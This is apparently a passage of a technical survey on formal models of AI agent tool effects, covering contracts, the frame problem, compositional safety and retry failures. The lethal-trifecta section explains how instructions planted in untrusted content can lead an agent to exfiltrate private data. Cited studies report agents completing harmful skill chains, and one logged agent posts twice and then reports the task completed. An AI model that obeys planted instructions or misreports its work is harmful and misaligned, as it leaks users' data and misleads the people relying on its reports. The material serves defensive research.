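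The argument for brevity is also much stronger for hints than for the missing information itself. The developer of `move_event` could already add a one-sentence note about the room change to the description, and a model might well read it and check the room before emailing the guests. But the host's software still couldn't use that sentence to work out that the email depends on something the move has changed.

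## What would a formal model of tool effects contain?

To work out that an email depends on something a calendar call has changed, software needs a description of `move_event`'s effects that it can compute with. Computer scientists have written such descriptions since the 1960s, first for ordinary programs, then for robots and later for web services. A model of tool effects can reuse most of its parts from this work, but it also has some of the same problems.

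### From pairs of states to contracts

The most complete description of a call would be a *relation* between states, which is a list of pairs (s, s′) where s is a state in which the call could start and s′ is a state in which it could then end. The same s can appear in several pairs. For example, a request to create a folder may succeed or fail for reasons that the description of s leaves out. Running call a and then call b can lead from s to s″ whenever a can lead from s to some s′ and b can lead from s′ to s″. A composition failure is an unwanted pair (s, s″) made of two steps that the tools' developers intended.

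Nobody could write out the whole list for a real tool. A contract replaces it with two conditions, and the usual notation for one, the *Hoare triple*, goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969):

```
{P} t {Q}    if P is true before t starts, Q is true when t finishes
```

P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. Nothing follows from the triple if P is false at the start or if t never finishes.

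Triples are useful because they combine. If a leads from P to Q, and b leads from P′ to Q′, then running a and b in sequence leads from P to Q′, provided that Q implies P′:

```
{P} a {Q}      Q implies P′      {P′} b {Q′}
---------------------------------------------
              {P} a; b {Q′}
```

In Hoare's version, Q and P′ must be identical, but a second rule lets one replace a postcondition with anything it implies. Together, the two rules give the form above. Hoare also recommended using such conditions as documentation. Anyone who relies only on a subroutine's stated conditions can later replace it with another that meets them. Similarly, a host could swap one calendar service for another if both came with contracts.

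### Three files and a missing folder

A simplified version of the disputed Gemini CLI incident illustrates the rule. Files a, b and c are in the folder `old`. The agent calls `mkdir` to create the folder `new`, then calls `move` on each file in turn, with `new` as the destination. In this example, `move` puts a file inside the destination if the destination is a folder. Otherwise, it gives the file the destination's name and overwrites any file that already has it.

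| After this call | If `mkdir` worked | If `mkdir` failed |
|---|---|---|
| `move(a, new)` | `new` is a folder holding a | `new` is a file with a's contents |
| `move(b, new)` | `new` holds a and b | `new` is a file with b's contents |
| `move(c, new)` | `new` holds a, b and c | `new` is a file with c's contents |

In the right-hand column every move works as its developer intended, and two files are lost. The contracts for the two tools might be:

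```
{true}                        mkdir(new)      {folder(new) or error}
{folder(new) and x in old}    move(x, new)    {folder(new) and x in new}
```

The precondition `true` means that an agent can call `mkdir` in any state. The sequence rule allows the first move to follow `mkdir` only if "`new` is a folder or there was an error" implies "`new` is a folder". This implication doesn't hold, so the proof fails here, before any file has moved.

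One fix is to continue only if `mkdir` reports no error. This is slightly too strict, because `mkdir` also reports an error when the folder already exists, in which case the moves would be safe. Checking whether `new` is a folder tests exactly the condition the moves require.

Even if the folder exists, these contracts don't prove that all three files survive. The contract for `move(b, new)` guarantees that b ends up in `new`, but a tool that emptied the folder first would also satisfy it. After three moves, we can prove only that c is there.

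### What a call leaves unchanged

This gap is the *frame problem*, the difficulty of stating what an action doesn't change without listing it all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. These rules don't logically imply that a freshly painted object keeps its colour when it moves, so somebody has to add that as a further rule. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules. For 20 tools and 50 properties, that would be close to 1,000 rules, most of them trivial, such as "sending an email does not rename a file".

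Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, proposed a convention that avoids this. Their program planned the actions of a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. It described each action by its preconditions, an *add list* of facts that become true, and a *delete list* of facts that one can no longer rely on. Any fact on neither list stays as it was:

```
new facts = (old facts − delete list) + add list
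```

For `move(b, new)`, the delete list contains "b is in `old`" and the add list contains "b is in `new`". Neither list contains "a is in `new`", so it stays true after the move, and the proof that three files survive now works.

However, the convention makes an incomplete description more dangerous, because leaving out an effect amounts to asserting that it doesn't happen. If the lists for `move_event` cover only the meeting's time, software that follows the convention will treat the meeting as still being in Room 4, which is the mistake the agent made in its email.

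The delete list also offers a cheap remedy. Nilsson and Fikes used it for any fact that might have stopped being true, even if nothing could replace it:

```
move_event(e, old_time, new_time)
  precondition:   time(e, old_time)
  delete list:    time(e, old_time), room(e, any)
  add list:       time(e, new_time)
```

This marks whatever anyone knew about the room as out of date, without specifying which room the meeting will get or whether the room will change. If the precondition for the email is that the sender knows the room, the sequence rule now blocks the email until another call looks up the room.

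Facts derived from other facts need more care. If the program had inferred from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, it had to delete that conclusion when either box moved. Nilsson and Fikes therefore stored each derived fact with the basic facts it depended on. An agent's context doesn't record these dependencies. If the model wrote "everyone is free" after checking Thursday's calendars, that sentence stays in the context after the meeting has moved to Friday.

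### Indirect effects

*Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) describes the *ramification problem* as the dual of the frame problem. The ramification problem concerns the facts that must change, directly or indirectly, when an action occurs. The room change and the backups that PocketOS lost with its storage volume are both examples.

One approach is to write the indirect effects into the description of the action. PDDL, a language that Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined for a planning competition, can express effects that occur only under certain conditions. Their introductory example is a briefcase, and moving it also moves everything inside. The goal is to get the briefcase and a dictionary to the office while leaving a paycheck at home, so a planner has to notice that the paycheck is in the briefcase and take it out first. A description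 of volume deletion could have the same structure:

```
(:action delete_volume
  :parameters (?v - volume)
  :precondition (active ?v)
  :effect (and (not (active ?v))
               (forall (?b - backup)
                 (when (stored-in ?b ?v)
                       (not (available ?b))))))
```

Deleting a volume makes every backup stored in it unavailable. A planner that had to keep a backup available would look for a way to copy it elsewhere before deleting the volume.

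Conditional effects also suit the `move` command. In PDDL, an action with a `when` clause can run whether or not the condition is true, and the condition only determines the action's effects. The folder's existence is such a condition, since `move` runs either way.

*Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) uses electric circuits to show that writing every indirect effect into every action becomes unmanageable. In its example, a switch belongs to n circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb. The effect on the bulbs depends on the positions of all the second switches, so a full description of the first switch needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ separate laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits. In the worst case, adding one new dependency means rewriting all the existing laws. Descriptions of tools have the same problem. If a company sets its calendar to notify guests of every change, that setting alters the effects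 of every tool that edits the calendar, including tools whose developers have never heard of it.

General rules about the state can leave the effects of a change ambiguous, though it seems simpler to state only those rules and let software work out the consequences. Suppose a calendar has the rule that no two meetings can share a room at the same time. If the budget meeting in Room 4 moves to Friday at ten, when another meeting already has that room, the rule doesn't determine which meeting must move to a different room, because giving Room 7 to either would satisfy it. Thielscher's circuit has the same ambiguity. Its light is on exactly when both switches are closed, so if someone closes the first switch while the second is already closed, either the light comes on or the second switch jumps open. Both outcomes satisfy the rule. Thielscher's solution is to state which change causes which.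 For the calendar, that would mean stating that moving a meeting into an occupied room causes the moved meeting to get a different one.

### Preconditions that nobody listed

Lists of preconditions are also incomplete. McCarthy's *Circumscription* introduces the *qualification problem* with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. You can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

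Sending an email requires a valid address, but it can also fail because the access token has expired, the attachment is too large, the sender has reached a daily limit or the provider has suspended the account. McCarthy proposed assuming that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply an obstacle. He describes the resulting conclusion as a conjecture, which a new fact can overturn.

For tools, this means that even a carefully written precondition can't guarantee success. The postcondition must allow for failure, as the one for `mkdir` does, and something has to check which outcome occurred. A precondition is still valuable for obstacles that don't produce an error. The email service will normally report an expired token, but nothing will report that the room in the email is wrong.

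### Footprints and the order of calls

Many questions about a sequence don't require full contracts. For example, to tell whether the email could depend on the move, we only need to know which resources each call reads and writes. These two sets are the call's *footprint*.

The idea comes from programming languages. Lucassen's 1987 MIT thesis, *Types and Effects*, proposed that every expression in a program should have both a type and an effect. The type describes the value the expression may return, and the effect describes what it may do to named regions of memory. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) developed the approach further. In these terms, the input and output schemas in MCP give a tool a type, but MCP describes the tool's effect only through four yes-or-no hints.

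Write R(a) for the set of resources that call a reads and W(a) for the set it writes. Calls a and b can swap places without changing the result if:

```
W(a) ∩ (R(b) ∪ W(b)) = ∅    and    W(b) ∩ R(a) = ∅
```

The condition means that neither call writes anything the other reads or writes. It goes back to Bernstein's *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing* (1966), which examined when two parts of a program could run at the same time and still produce the same results.

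Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, give footprints to the tools of a simulated office, including these calendar tools:

| Call | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `update_event(17)` | event 17 | event 17 |
| `update_event(23)` | event 23 | event 23 |
| `find_events()` | all events | nothing |

The two updates share no resources, so they pass the test and can run in either order. An update and a search fail it because the update writes an event that the search reads, so a search that runs first returns the old time.

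Now suppose that `update_event` also finds a free room, as `move_event` does, and that both updates move a meeting to Friday at ten. Each call then reads and writes the list of room bookings for that hour, and whichever runs first gets the better room. The calls pass the test only because their declared footprints omit this list. The test is reliable only if the footprints leave nothing out. Including too much is safer, since it can only forbid swaps that would have been harmless.

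The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Temple University's *CIS 307* course notes point out that two activities that fail it may still have a predictable result. For example, two additions to a stock count fail it, although they commute. *Commutativity Analysis* describes a compiler that looks for operations that commute and runs them in parallel. The compiler has to analyse what the operations compute, which a footprint doesn't record.

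Someone also has to decide what counts as a resource. Two calls to the same service may both add a line to its audit log and use up some of its hourly quota. If the footprints include the log and the quota, almost no calls can swap order. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a joke by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that makes a similar point. In it, every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so turning off the fridge changes an astronomical number of things. The assumption that most actions leave most things alone works only with a sensible choice of things, which for tools depends on the task. For example, the order of lines in the log matters to an auditor but not to a person booking a meeting.

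### Combining contracts with footprints

*Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the footprint into the contract. It adds a connective, written `*`. The expression P * F means that P and F are both true and that they describe separate parts of the state. The logic's *frame rule* is:

```
      {P} t {Q}
---------------------
  {P * F} t {Q * F}
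```

If t leads from P to Q, then any fact F that was true of a separate part of the state is still true afterwards. The original version of this rule also requires that t not change any program variable mentioned in F. A developer therefore needs to describe only the part of the state that a tool uses, and others can rely on their own facts about the rest after the call, even if the developer didn't know about those facts.

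In the file example, P covers the file `old/b`, the unused name `new/b` and the fact that `new` is a folder. F is the fact that `new/a` has a's contents. P and F describe separate things, so the second move leaves a's contents intact. If the folder is missing, a's contents are in a file called `new`, and the second move writes to that file. F then describes a file that the second move uses, so the frame rule doesn't apply.

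The rule differs from the STRIPS convention because a triple in separation logic is valid only if the call stays within the part of the state that P describes, apart from anything new it creates. A triple for `move_event` that covered only the meeting's time would be false, because the call also touches room bookings. Someone trying to prove the triple from the tool's code would find the mistake. In STRIPS, a description with the same omission would look complete.

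### An earlier attempt with web services

Researchers have tried to put preconditions and effects into the descriptions of online services before. OWL-S, submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004, was a vocabulary for describing web services so that software could find, combine and call them. It distinguished a service's outputs, the information it returns, from its effects on the world. A bookseller could state that a purchase requires a valid credit card, returns a receipt, charges the card and makes the customer the owner of a book.

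OWL-S never became a W3C standard, and public web services made little use of it. There is little direct evidence about why, but the standard that W3C did adopt in 2007, SAWSDL, is a clue. SAWSDL lets a developer link parts of an ordinary service description to concepts in a shared vocabulary. It was based on an earlier proposal, WSDL-S, but dropped that proposal's fields for preconditions and effects. OWL-S allowed several languages for writing these conditions, so the same program might not have been able to read two correct descriptions.

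Incentives probably mattered as well. A company had to pay for writing the descriptions, while the benefit depended on other companies using the same vocabulary and on software that could plan with it. Programmers may also have had little need for the descriptions, because they usually chose a service once, read its documentation and wrote the calls by hand. That explanation is weaker for agents, which choose tools while they run. Who writes the descriptions, and in what vocabulary, is much the same problem for MCP servers today.

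Researchers have begun to apply the older notations to agents. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) writes tool contracts as Hoare triples, and *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) uses preconditions and effects like those of STRIPS and PDDL.

### What makes agent tools harder

Uncertain outcomes are awkward but possible to describe. A relation can have several end states for one starting state, and Thielscher's system does the equivalent by giving one action several laws. The 1998 version of PDDL allows "or" in preconditions but not in effects, so it can't express that `mkdir` either creates a folder or fails. Uncertainty also complicates later calls. If a payment call times out, the customer may or may not have paid, and the next call is safe only if its precondition holds in both cases. Each further uncertain call can double the number of cases, unless the agent stops to find out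 which case it is in.

Other people and programs also change the state between calls. The sequence rule assumes that whatever was true when the first call finished is still true when the second starts, and Hoare listed parallel execution among the topics he had not covered. If another program deletes the folder after `mkdir` succeeds, the files are lost even though the proof is correct. Later logics add a condition about what others may do, such as "nobody else deletes `new`". *Modeling Actions with Ramifications in Nondeterministic, Concurrent, and Continuous Domains* (Thielscher, 2000) combines indirect effects with uncertain and simultaneous ones in a single theory. The mathematics is therefore available, but an agent's host often can't enforce such a condition on a shared calendar or folder.

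A more basic obstacle is that the user of a remote tool cannot examine its program. Hoare's paper begins from the premise that one can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Effect systems also rely on the text, and Talpin and Jouvelot's *Polymorphic type region and effect inference* describes how software can examine a program to determine the effects of its expressions automatically. Without the text, a contract for a remote tool is either a claim by its developer or a guess based on its behaviour, and a server update can suddenly make either one false. The proof rules still work, but their conclusions are no more certain than the contracts they start from.

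Tools that accept arbitrary commands are even harder to model. A shell runs whatever command the agent writes, and the only contract that covers every command is `{true} shell(c) {true}`, which is correct but gives no information about what the command changes. The shell's footprint is everything it has permission to reach. Kovalenko and Redchych handle unknown arguments similarly, by replacing them with a wildcard that matches every resource of that kind. This is safe, but a call that may write anything conflicts with every call that reads or writes.

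Software can narrow the footprint by examining the command. `ls` lists files and `rm` deletes them, so a contract could have a separate case for each. But a command such as `sh fix.sh` runs a script, and its effects depend on the file's contents at that moment, which an earlier call may have written or downloaded. No general method can determine in advance what every script will do. Limiting the shell from outside is more dependable. If the operating system lets the shell write to only one folder and blocks its network access, its footprint includes no writes outside that folder, whatever command it runs.

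## If every tool is safe alone, is the set safe?

Since full contracts take so much work, a company might settle for the simpler policy of reviewing each tool by itself and letting agents use any combination of the tools that pass. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that this policy can fail even if every review is correct.

### Two safe tools and a forbidden result

Spera describes a system by its *capabilities*, the things it can do, such as searching for flights or reading a database. Rules connect them. A rule of the form "A and B together give C" adds C only when the system has both A and B. The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything the system could eventually do if it started with that set. Computing it means applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its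 closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

The smallest counterexample needs three capabilities and one rule. Spera leaves them abstract, but they could be these:

```
u1 = read customer records
u2 = post to a public website
f  = publish customer records      (forbidden)

rule:  u1 and u2 together give f

cl({u1})     = {u1}                safe
cl({u2})     = {u2}                safe
cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}         unsafe
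```

The rule applies only when the system has both tools, and the system can then reach f. With either tool alone, the rule lacks a condition, so a reviewer who approves one tool by itself has made no mistake.

Many software diagrams have an arrow from u to v when having u is enough to get v. Such a diagram can't show that u1 and u2 give f only when combined. Any path from the pair to f starts at one of the two tools, which makes that tool look dangerous by itself, and if there is no path, the pair looks safe. Combining safe sets in such a diagram always gives a safe set, so anyone who draws the system this way has already assumed that separate reviews are enough.

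One could add a node that means "has both u1 and u2" and draw an arrow from it to f. Spera accepts this but points out that the extra node isn't a capability that any tool has. Unlike the other nodes, it would also have to become active only when both of its incoming arrows do, which restates the original rule.

### How far the theorem reaches

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and says the mathematical phenomenon is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how someone can gain extra privileges by combining capabilities. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), restates the theorem with a single logical rule, "p1 and p2 imply q", and observes that any system with such rules behaves this way.

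The theorem establishes that some safe sets combine into an unsafe one, but not how many do. Separate reviews are still useful. Adding capabilities never shrinks the closure, so a tool that is unsafe alone makes every set that includes it unsafe.

In Spera's model, the remedy is to compute the closure of everything the agent will have. This is fast, and if the whole set is safe, so is every smaller set within it. It is much harder to list all the smallest unsafe combinations in advance so that a host can check any proposed set against them. Deciding whether a given set belongs on that list is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case. In practice, the bigger obstacle is getting the rules. Software can apply "u1 and u2 together give f" only after somebody has written it down, and tool descriptions rarely include such rules.

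The closure also covers only what a system could do. An agent might have both tools for years without publishing a customer record. Because a set has no order or amounts, the model is a poor fit for several of the failures described earlier. For example, an agent that looks up the new meeting room before emailing the guests has the same tools as one that doesn't, so a rule forbidding the combination would stop both. The model fits best where data reaches the wrong place through another call.

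Spera also measured how common joint dependencies are. Of 900 sequences of tool use from two public test collections, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more capabilities together. Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless, so the figure isn't an accident rate. Useful work often has this structure, as in Spera's travel example, where an itinerary requires both a flight booking and a hotel booking. The figure's origin is also unclear, because Spera's follow-up reports the same percentage for sessions in a telecoms system with 12 capabilities.

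### When separate checks are enough

Checking each tool separately works when the tools share no resources, which follows from the frame rule. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the rule to agents by giving each action a certificate that covers only the resources that action reads and writes, so the certificates can be combined.

The property must also concern only one part of the state. An airline and a hotel may keep their bookings in separate systems, but the traveller's budget covers both. The model's context is another hidden connection, because an agent can read from a customer database and write to a public website even if the two share no resources.

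Tools that do share resources are still safe together if every call preserves the property in question. Write I for an invariant, such as "the total spent so far is at most 1,500 euros". Then:

```
{I} a {I}        {I} b {I}
--------------------------
       {I} a; b {I}
```

If the invariant I is true at the start, and every call preserves it (whenever I is true before the call, it is true after), then I holds after any number of calls in any order. In the earlier trip example, checking each price against a running total preserves I, but checking it against the full budget doesn't. *AEROS* (2026), a design for robot software, uses one central program to check the invariants on every action, so they hold no matter which module supplies the skill. *ChainCaps* (2026) relies on a similar property for data, which can lose permissions as it passes from tool to tool but can't gain any.

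This doesn't contradict Spera's theorem, because the two checks cover different states. In the counterexample, the reviewer considers each tool on its own. To show that a call preserves I, the reviewer must consider every state in which I is true, including states that other tools produced. A system with u1 is safe, but adding u2 makes it unsafe, so u2 would fail this stricter check. Developers can still review tools one at a time, provided they know in advance which invariants matter.

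The calls must also run one after another. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) describes how databases apply the same principle to *transactions*, which are groups of operations that belong together. If each transaction keeps the data correct by itself, so does any sequence of them. But suppose a table must always contain at least one user, and two transactions run at the same time without coordination. Each deletes a different one of the last two users after checking that one would remain, and together they empty the table. The risk depends on the invariant as well as the operation. For instance, simultaneous additions to a counter can push it above a maximum but not below a minimum.

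### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known dangerous combination for agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted content may get the agent to fetch private data and send it out.

In Spera's notation, this is the rule "private data, untrusted content and external communication together give data theft". An agent that can't send anything out can't deliver the data, one without private data has little to steal, and one that reads only trusted content gives the attacker no way to influence it. If three tools each supply one of these parts, checking the tools in pairs won't find the risk. Twenty tools form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three, which is another reason to check the whole set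 at once.

The third pair is safe only against theft, because an agent with private data and a way to send it can still leak something by accident, as in the earlier medical appointment example. Whether a set of tools counts as safe always depends on which outcomes someone has chosen to forbid.

A real tool can also supply more than one of the three parts. An email account contains private data, and anyone can add untrusted content to it by sending a message. Willison cites GitHub's MCP server as a single server that had all three. He also argues that MCP makes the three parts easy to combine, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A company can fix a leak in its own product, but it can't control what its customers connect to it. The protocol's maintainers agree that the risk comes from the session rather than from any one server. In the Model Context Protocol post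 on annotations, they write that a tool such as `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether, since he doesn't trust filters that catch 95% of attacks. The advice is sound, but following it means giving up some useful assistants. One that reads incoming email and replies to it, for example, needs all three parts.

### How many combinations could do harm

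*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looks for risky pairs in ClawHub, a public registry of agent *skills*. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user adds to an agent. The paper's framework, SkillReact, assumes that all installed skills run in one session with no barriers between them, so the agent has every capability that any of them provides.

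A scanner searched the text and code of 1,520 skills for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network and starting programs. The researchers defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities, and 869 skills contained at least one by themselves. The other 651 skills passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. The scanner flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone. In most of the flagged pairs, that combination was reading files and sending data out.

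Many of these were false alarms. The scanner reacts to words as well as code, so a sentence like "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a skill handles passwords and keys. The researchers therefore sampled 200 matches, each a pair and one forbidden combination. Two language models assessed every match, and then a person reviewed it. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

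A pair can have several matches, so this estimate doesn't translate directly into a share of pairs. If each pair's matches are either all real or all false, about 4% of the pairs are risky. Without that assumption, the share is at most about 7%. The only human reviewer saw the models' answers before deciding and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed. The models may have been right every time, but their answers may also have influenced the reviewer. The study covers only pairs, so it would miss a danger that needs three skills.

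The researchers built a check that runs in less than a millisecond when a user installs a skill. However, ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs. The scanner would flag about ten of these pairs on average, and only about two of the flagged pairs would be real risks. Users would probably learn to ignore such warnings.

### How often agents did the harmful thing

A risky pair of tools does harm only if an agent combines them in the risky way. Wang, Qian and colleagues tested nine models on three pairs, each of which could be used to download a program from the internet and run it. They asked each model directly to do this, three times per pair. For the three Claude models, they recorded the commands the models issued. The other six models had no tools, so the researchers could only judge whether the written replies complied.

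| Model | Evidence | Download and run | Download only | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Commands | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Commands | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Reply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | Reply | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GLM 5.1 | Reply | 3 | 0 | 6 |
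| Qwen 3.7 Max | Reply | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The striking differences between models are little evidence about combinations of skills. The researchers repeated the request to the six models without tools while changing which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills at all, so the risky pair evidently didn't make them more willing to comply. The trials mainly measured whether models obey an explicit request, but in a composition failure nobody asks for the harmful result.

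Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, came closer to that situation. They wrote 150 cases, each with one skill that only finds things and another that can act on them. The prompts described an ordinary task and didn't tell the agent to chain the skills. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent changed something in a simulated environment and the change affected the target the first skill had found. With both skills available, 33.6% of trials were harmful on average across nine models, from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. With only the finding skill, no trials were harmful, and with only the acting skill the average was 1.4%.

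The design nearly guarantees the contrast with single skills, because a skill that can only read can't change anything, and a skill that acts has no target until something supplies one. The differences between models are more informative. With the same skills and prompts, some models almost always completed the harmful chain and others almost never did.

Xie and colleagues write the risk of a particular chain as a product:

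```
risk = P(agent follows the chain) × P(harm, if it does)
```

SkillReact estimates that a harmful chain exists for 4% of skill pairs, but this figure measures neither probability. The 33.6% is the share of trials in which an agent completed such a chain, across 150 cases that the researchers built to contain one. Multiplying the two figures would not give a failure rate for everyday use, because people don't choose their skills at random and most of their tasks don't resemble those cases.

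## What goes wrong when calls are retried, abandoned or run at the same time?

A call can interact with an earlier attempt at the same call, as well as with calls to other tools. In the earlier example, an agent paid an invoice twice after the reply to its first request was lost. Suppose the invoice was for 40 euros. After the first payment the agent received a timeout, as it would have if the request had never reached the service, so it could not tell whether the payment had gone through.

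### One timeout, two histories

If the payment went through, the agent must not send it again. If it didn't, the agent must send it again or the invoice stays unpaid. Wang calls this situation *operational ambiguity*. Write h and h′ for two histories of what has happened in the world, Γ(h) for what the interface shows the agent after h, and A(h) for the set of actions that would be safe and would suit the task after h. The interface is ambiguous when:

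```
Γ(h) = Γ(h′)    and    A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅
```

The agent can base its choice only on what it sees, so any rule it follows will be wrong in at least one of the histories, however capable the model is.

The definition depends on what counts as a safe action. If the task allows the agent to hand the question to a person, doing so is acceptable in both histories and the ambiguity disappears. That person then has to find out about the invoice.

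An interface can remove the ambiguity in two ways. It can reveal which history holds, for example with a tool that looks up whether an invoice has been paid. Or it can make one action safe in both, so that the agent doesn't need to know. The usual device for this is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the key along with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without acting a second time:

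```
pay(invoice=552, amount=40, key="inv-552")   -> timeout
pay(invoice=552, amount=40, key="inv-552")   -> paid
```

After the second call, the customer has paid once, whether or not the first call went through. Similarly, a guarded write to a shared record goes through only if the record is still at the version the agent read, so it can't overwrite a colleague's newer edit.

Wang tested these remedies in a benchmark called AFT-Bench, using six workloads and three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol). Each comparison changed only the interface and kept the task, service, fault and model the same. When the service acted but its reply never arrived, interfaces with features such as keys cut duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). Stronger safeguards cut unsafe commits by 50.0 points. An unsafe commit is a write that goes through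 even though the record or the agent's permissions have changed in the meantime. When the tool misreported its result, letting the agent verify the outcome cut false final claims by 27.8 points.

The effect behind that last average varied widely between models. Verification helped DeepSeek by 47.9 points and Qwen by 35.4, but made no difference to GPT, which already reported cautiously enough to avoid the errors. Wang also injected every fault deliberately, so the figures measure how much an interface helps once a reply has gone missing, but not how often that happens.

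### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

A double payment is one of eight results in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue. They call these results anomalies and divide them into three groups. The first group arises when nobody can tell whether a call took effect, the second from the structure of a single task, and the third when an effect interacts with another agent or an outsider. In the table, a *compensation* is a later action meant to cancel an earlier effect, such as a refund.

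| Group | Anomaly | What happens | What the tool would have to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | Pay, get no reply, pay again. Both payments go through. | A way to recognise a repeat, such as a key |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | Pay, get no reply, close the order. No payment went through. | A reliable answer about the outcome, such as a status lookup |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | Pay, get no reply, issue a refund. There was no payment. | A status lookup, or a refund that first checks for a payment |
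| Workflow | Uncompensated residue | Book a non-refundable flight, then abandon the trip. The ticket remains. | A temporary hold, or a cancellation with known terms |
| Workflow | Premature externalization | Send a job offer before approval. The manager then says no. | A quote, a dry run or a hold that expires |
| Workflow | Contaminated speculation | One branch of the task reserves a room, and another sends invitations naming it. The host drops the first branch and releases the room. | Stable identifiers, so that the host can see the dependency and delay the invitations |
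| Interaction | Conflicting externalization | Two agents revise the same version of a page and both publish. | A statement of which calls commute, or a service that puts them in order |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | Send an order, then withdraw it. The supplier has already bought materials. | Control over who sees an effect before it is final |

The uncertainty group has three anomalies, one for each risky thing a host can do without knowing whether a call worked: repeat it, carry on as if it had worked, or try to cancel it. Refunding a payment without knowing whether it went through counts as an anomaly even if it turns out that it did, because the host was only guessing.

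Contaminated speculation resembles a dirty read in a database, where one transaction relies on data that another later withdraws. Cancelling the invitations wouldn't prevent it, because the guests would already have seen the wrong room on them.

Whether an early effect is a failure depends on what the user will accept. A company may be willing to send an offer and withdraw it later, and in a negotiation it has no alternative.

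Trofimov and Novikov conjecture that every loss of control their model can represent belongs to one of the three groups. They leave out bad plans, tools with false labels, and problems with what an agent reads. The calendar mix-up, in which the agent emailed an outdated room number, seems to be a problem with what the agent read, so the catalogue doesn't cover every composition failure.

### Four limits for hosts

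Many hosts can only call a tool and read its reply. Trofimov and Novikov argue that such a host can't provide certain guarantees, however well its developers write it.

1. It can't both finish a task after an ambiguous call and guarantee a correct result, unless the tool offers some way to settle the outcome. Repeating the call risks a duplicate, and carrying on risks a missing effect. A refund may be spurious, while giving up without one may leave a payment behind. Waiting avoids all four risks, but then the task never ends.
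2. It can't in general repair a conflict between two irreversible effects whose order matters. A repair would undo one effect and apply it again after the other, which irreversibility rules out. Something has to order the calls beforehand.
3. It can't take back what outsiders have done in response to an effect. Withdrawing the order doesn't return the supplier's materials. The only protection is to control who sees the order before it is final.
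4. It can't release several irreversible effects on different tools as a single unit. If the host crashes after the first release, it may be unable either to complete the set or to undo it. The tools would have to support a two-step protocol, in which each first promises that it can act and then acts on a signal.

These arguments are informal, and Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs to future work. The first and fourth are hard to doubt because they rest on classical results about unreliable networks and databases. The second allows for exceptions, since a service may have its own way of reconciling two changes.

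### When checking first fails

The obvious response to a timeout is to look up what happened before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this can't always work. The difficulty is a request that is slow rather than lost. In one recorded run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn:

```
 0 s   publish the post         -> timeout
       list recent posts        -> the post isn't there
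       publish the post again   -> ok
90 s   the first request takes effect, and the post is up twice
```

The agent checked, as a careful engineer would, and still posted twice. It then reported the task as completed.

The proof compares two worlds in which a write without a key has timed out. In the first, the request never takes effect. In the second, it takes effect after a delay δ. Suppose an agent relies only on what it observes and always finishes the task in the first world within time T, which requires resending the request by then. Let λ be the lag before a new effect shows up in lookups. If δ is longer than T + λ, the agent sees the same things in both worlds before resending, so it also resends in the second. The original request then takes effect as well, producing a duplicate. Only a known limit on the delay would help, because the agent could wait that long before checking.

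To measure how often this matters, Li built LIMBO, a set of six simulated services covering social posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carried out tasks such as billing several customers, while the software injected one of twelve kinds of fault, and a ledger recorded every effect. The study has 25,930 runs with nine models. These are the duplicate rates for the most revealing faults, when the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once:

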